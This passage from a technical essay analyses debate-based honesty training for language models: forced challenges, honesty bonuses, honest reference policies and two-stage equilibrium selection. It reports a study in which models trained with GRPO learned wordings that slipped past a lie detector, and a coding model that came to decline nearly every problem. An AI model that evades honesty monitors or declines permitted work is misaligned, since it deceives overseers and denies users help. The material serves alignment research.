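A model can also avoid lying by declining to answer. Suppose the proposer may decline, for a payoff of 0, and the reference is honest 20% of the time, lies 1% of the time and declines 79% of the time. A critic who challenged this proposer would lose on average, so the reference is already optimal and the limit still declines 79% of the time. Training for honesty can produce a model that mostly declines. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a coding model without an auditor, it came to decline nearly every problem.

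A more drastic option is to remove lies from the reference. This puts an infinite penalty on lies, which would keep the proposer honest at every temperature, even when an accepted lie earns more than the truth. But the designer would need a filter that recognizes lies, and a cautious filter would also block true claims that resemble them. If the only correct answer to a hard question is blocked, no reward can make the proposer give it. The critic would also never see a lie in training, so it would learn only that challenges fail and would be unprepared if the proposer's behavior changed afterward.

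### Rewarding honesty directly

If the proposer earns a bonus β for every honest claim, an accepted lie earns β less than an accepted truth, as in the near-ties discussed earlier. The odds of lying are then at most their reference value times exp(−β/τ), so a bonus of 0.04 gives the same guarantee as 1% forced challenges.

The bonus can itself shrink to zero, as long as it shrinks more slowly than the temperature. To see why, let h(x) be the probability that strategy x is honest, and add βh(x) to the first player's payoff. The comparison that proved the projection theorem now gives, for every Nash equilibrium (x*, y*) of the original game,

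h(x_τ) ≥ h(x*) − (τ/β) × [KL(x*||x0) + KL(y*||y0)].

If the bonus β and the ratio τ/β both go to zero as the temperature τ does, the limit is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and no optimal strategy is more honest. Setting β = √τ meets both conditions. At a temperature of 0.01, the bonus is 0.1, which divides the odds of lying by at least 22,000. If β stays proportional to τ, its effect on the odds doesn't grow as τ shrinks, and some lying can remain in the limit.

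A designer who knows the whole game can get the same result in two stages, by first finding the set of optimal strategies and then choosing the most honest one. For a matrix game, both stages are linear programs. The first computes the value v, and the second maximizes h(x) over the strategies that guarantee at least v. *Improved guarantees for optimal Nash equilibrium seeking and bilevel variational inequalities* (2023) considers the more general problem of minimizing a secondary measure over all the solutions to a first problem.

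Two-stage selection can also handle near-ties if the first stage allows a small loss. If an accepted lie earns 0.01, the only equilibrium has a lying rate of 24.9% and a value of about 0.0025, while an honest proposer can guarantee 0. A designer who tolerates that loss of 0.0025 per debate can choose complete honesty, whereas the limit of the regularized equilibria would still have a lying rate of 24.9%. When an accepted lie earns 1, the loss from honesty is 0.2 per debate. But nobody can list the optimal strategies of a language model, so in practice a designer would probably have to use a bonus.

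*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large such payments must be when players learn from experience. A mediator pays each player a small bonus for following a target equilibrium and compensates the player when others depart from it, which makes the target strictly dominant. Over T rounds, the average payment can shrink like T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds, or 1,000 in total. No fixed total budget is enough, because the players could return to the old equilibrium once the money ran out.

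Games with several turns are harder to steer. If the mediator sees only the moves players actually make, no fixed cap on the payment per round works for every game. Debate training usually has this limitation, because the judge reads one transcript and doesn't see how the debaters would have replied to other arguments.

The strongest objection to an honesty bonus is that it needs a measure of honesty, which debate was meant to supply. An imperfect measure can also teach a model to lie in ways that the measure misses. Cundy and Gleave tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), using a detector that reads a language model's internal activations. They scored a truthful answer 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, and trained models on preferences generated from these scores.

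If the detector catches a lie with probability λ, the lie earns 2 − 3λ on average, which is less than the truth earns whenever λ is above 1/3, so catching half of all lies would be enough if every lie were equally easy to catch. But when Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, more than 85% of the answers were lies once the detection rate fell below about 75%, because training found wordings that the detector missed. A detection rate measured before training can therefore be much too optimistic, as can the judge's λ in forced challenges. With Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from a fixed set of answers and explores less, fewer than 25% of the answers were lies at realistic detection rates.

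With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, GRPO produced roughly 90% undetected lies when the KL penalty was weak, but the lying rate approached zero as the penalty grew. With a detector that caught about 91%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. Undetected lies earned more than the truth in this experiment, so an honest reference could restrain the model only while the temperature stayed high. Forced challenges and bonuses, however, need a low temperature to work. A designer who relies on an honest reference should therefore be wary of lowering the temperature before the incentives also favor honesty.

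### What the designer must be able to detect

| Remedy | What the designer must detect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forced challenges | Whether a challenged claim is false | In a random sample of debates |
| More honest reference | How often the reference lies on the questions it will face | Before training |
| Honesty bonus | Whether a claim is honest | For every claim, or for a random sample with a larger bonus |
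| Two-stage selection | How honest each strategy is and what payoff it guarantees | For every strategy under comparison |

Buhl and colleagues point out that developers need debate because they can't directly check whether a system's answers are true. A bonus on every claim would require them to check each one. An honest reference requires less checking because developers can estimate a lying rate from a sample, but the sample must include the questions whose answers are hardest to check. Leal's method sets the reference to the desired equilibrium, so the designer must likewise know that equilibrium in advance.

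Forced challenges fit debate best because they require only what debate already assumes, that the judge can recognize a lie after an opponent has argued against it. Setting the proposer's temperature much lower than the critic's requires the same ability, but relies on the critic's own rare challenges and is more sensitive to small biases in the judge. For both methods, the judge's random mistakes matter less than systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, while a human bias that favors certain false claims would reward those claims every time.

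Forced challenges also measure the lying rate, which win rates and exploitability don't measure. If the program forces challenges in 1% of 10,000 debates and the proposer lies 10% of the time, an accurate judge would find about 10 lies in 100 challenges, which gives an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The estimate misses any lie that the judge can't recognize, and forced challenges don't deter those lies either.
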